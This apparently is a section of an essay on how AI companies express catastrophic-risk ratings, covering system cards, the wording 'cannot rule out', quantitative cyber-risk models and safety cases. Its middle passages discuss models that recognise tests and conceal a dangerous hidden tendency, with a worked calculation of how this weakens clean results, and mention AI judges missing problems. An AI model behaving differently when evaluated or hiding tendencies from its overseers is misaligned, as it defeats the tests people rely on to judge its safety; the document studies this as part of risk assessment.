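The comparison with older models is more informative than the rating, because Anthropic gave several models the same rating even though it thought some were riskier than others. A company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product, so its admission that the risk has risen deserves some weight. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, contains a similar admission that the risk was "very low" but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

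Anthropic supported its risk rating of Opus 5 partly by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated "very low", and showed no new worrying alignment properties. It used similar reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for that model because its capabilities did not advance beyond Mythos Preview's. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that its overall assessment was unchanged.

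This saves work, and a weaker model is often less dangerous. But a model less capable than its predecessor can still be more inclined to deceive people, or have more users. The comparison therefore depends heavily on tests of how the model behaves. Any mistake in the assessment of Mythos Preview would also carry over to later assessments that relied on it.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card is sometimes more reassuring than its evidence supports. It questions whether the behavioural tests measure what they are supposed to, since models may notice that they are being tested. Anthropic also used AI judges that were very similar to the model they assessed, so they may have missed the same problems. The critique does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

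The effect of a model recognising a test can be large. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. If tests would reveal it 99% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.01 × 0.01)/(0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 0.01%

But if the model recognises half of the tests that would have exposed it, the tests reveal the tendency only about 50% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.5%, which is 50 times as high. To judge how reassuring a clean result is, readers need an estimate of how often the tests would have caught a model with the tendency.

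Anthropic could make its rating easier to check by writing it as a threshold statement. The company would name a harm, such as the model helping to disable the company's safeguards, and a period, such as the time the model is in use. It would then give the highest probability it accepts and explain why every credible estimate is lower. If it cannot defend any probability, it could still give critics specific claims to disprove by saying which abilities the model would need to cause the harm and how the tests showed that the model lacks them.

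### Reading "cannot rule out"

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not "rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber capabilities. Unlike "very low", this wording refers to a threshold, but it leaves open whether the model has reached it. A company could use these words whether it thinks the chance that its model is at the critical level is 2% or 90%.

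The statement also described the model's abilities rather than estimating the risk of catastrophe. A model with critical abilities that only a few trusted people can use could pose less risk than a model just short of the critical level that millions can use.

A company can still act on a possibility it cannot rule out, since a small precaution against a large loss is worthwhile even if the loss is unlikely. OpenAI's earlier statement was a reason for caution, but in September the company made a definite judgment and classified Astra as critical. It also restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

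### Attempts to calculate the risk

Some researchers are trying to estimate harm from test scores. Ziosi and colleagues describe several methods from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues divide a cyberattack into stages, find the ones that are difficult or expensive for attackers, and estimate how much AI reduces the cost of each. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt methods from aerospace and nuclear safety, working forwards from what a model can do and backwards from possible disasters.

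Murray, Barrett and colleagues developed a more complete procedure and used it to build nine models of cyber risk. It starts with a representative scenario, such as criminals using AI to attack small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The researchers divide the attack into steps and estimate how often, without AI, it happens and how much it costs. They then use test results to judge how much AI would change each figure, and combine the figures statistically.

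A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. The expected yearly loss is

groups × attacks per group × chance of success × loss per success

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks per group each year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Loss per successful attack | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **€10 million** | **€24 million** |

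AI adds €14 million a year to the loss. If the chance of success with AI could be anywhere from 6% to 12%, the total loss is €18 million to €36 million, of which AI adds €8 million to €26 million. A regulator who would accept an increase of at most €5 million can already say that the risk is too high. One who would accept up to €20 million cannot yet tell whether it is, and better evidence about the chance of success would help.

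The hardest step is judging what a test score implies for the chance of success. A model that solves 60% of hacking puzzles does not necessarily make a criminal 60% more likely to break into a real company. To estimate the effect, researchers can ask experts, or compare how well volunteers do with the model against how well other volunteers do without it. Ziosi and colleagues write that nobody has settled how to combine such different kinds of evidence.

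The nine models show that researchers can apply the procedure to more than one type of cyberattack, but not that its results are accurate. To check their accuracy, researchers would have to predict losses and compare the predictions with actual losses. This is feasible for ransomware, because attacks are common and companies can count what they lose. If a forecast proved three times too high, researchers would improve the model for the next year.

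Loss of control over AI offers no such opportunity. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data, and that a single risk of this kind may involve a family of interacting scenarios. A calculation could list the steps and state the assumptions, as Carlsmith's does, but nobody could check its result against past catastrophes, so an exact-looking score might hide more uncertainty than a word would.

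Some researchers propose that developers instead write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can aim to show that the probability of catastrophe is below a limit without estimating it exactly, much as calling a risk "unacceptably high" places it above a limit. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, because they cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of. The chance of such a gap may add more to the total risk than everything the safety case covers, as Ord and colleagues showed for scientific arguments.
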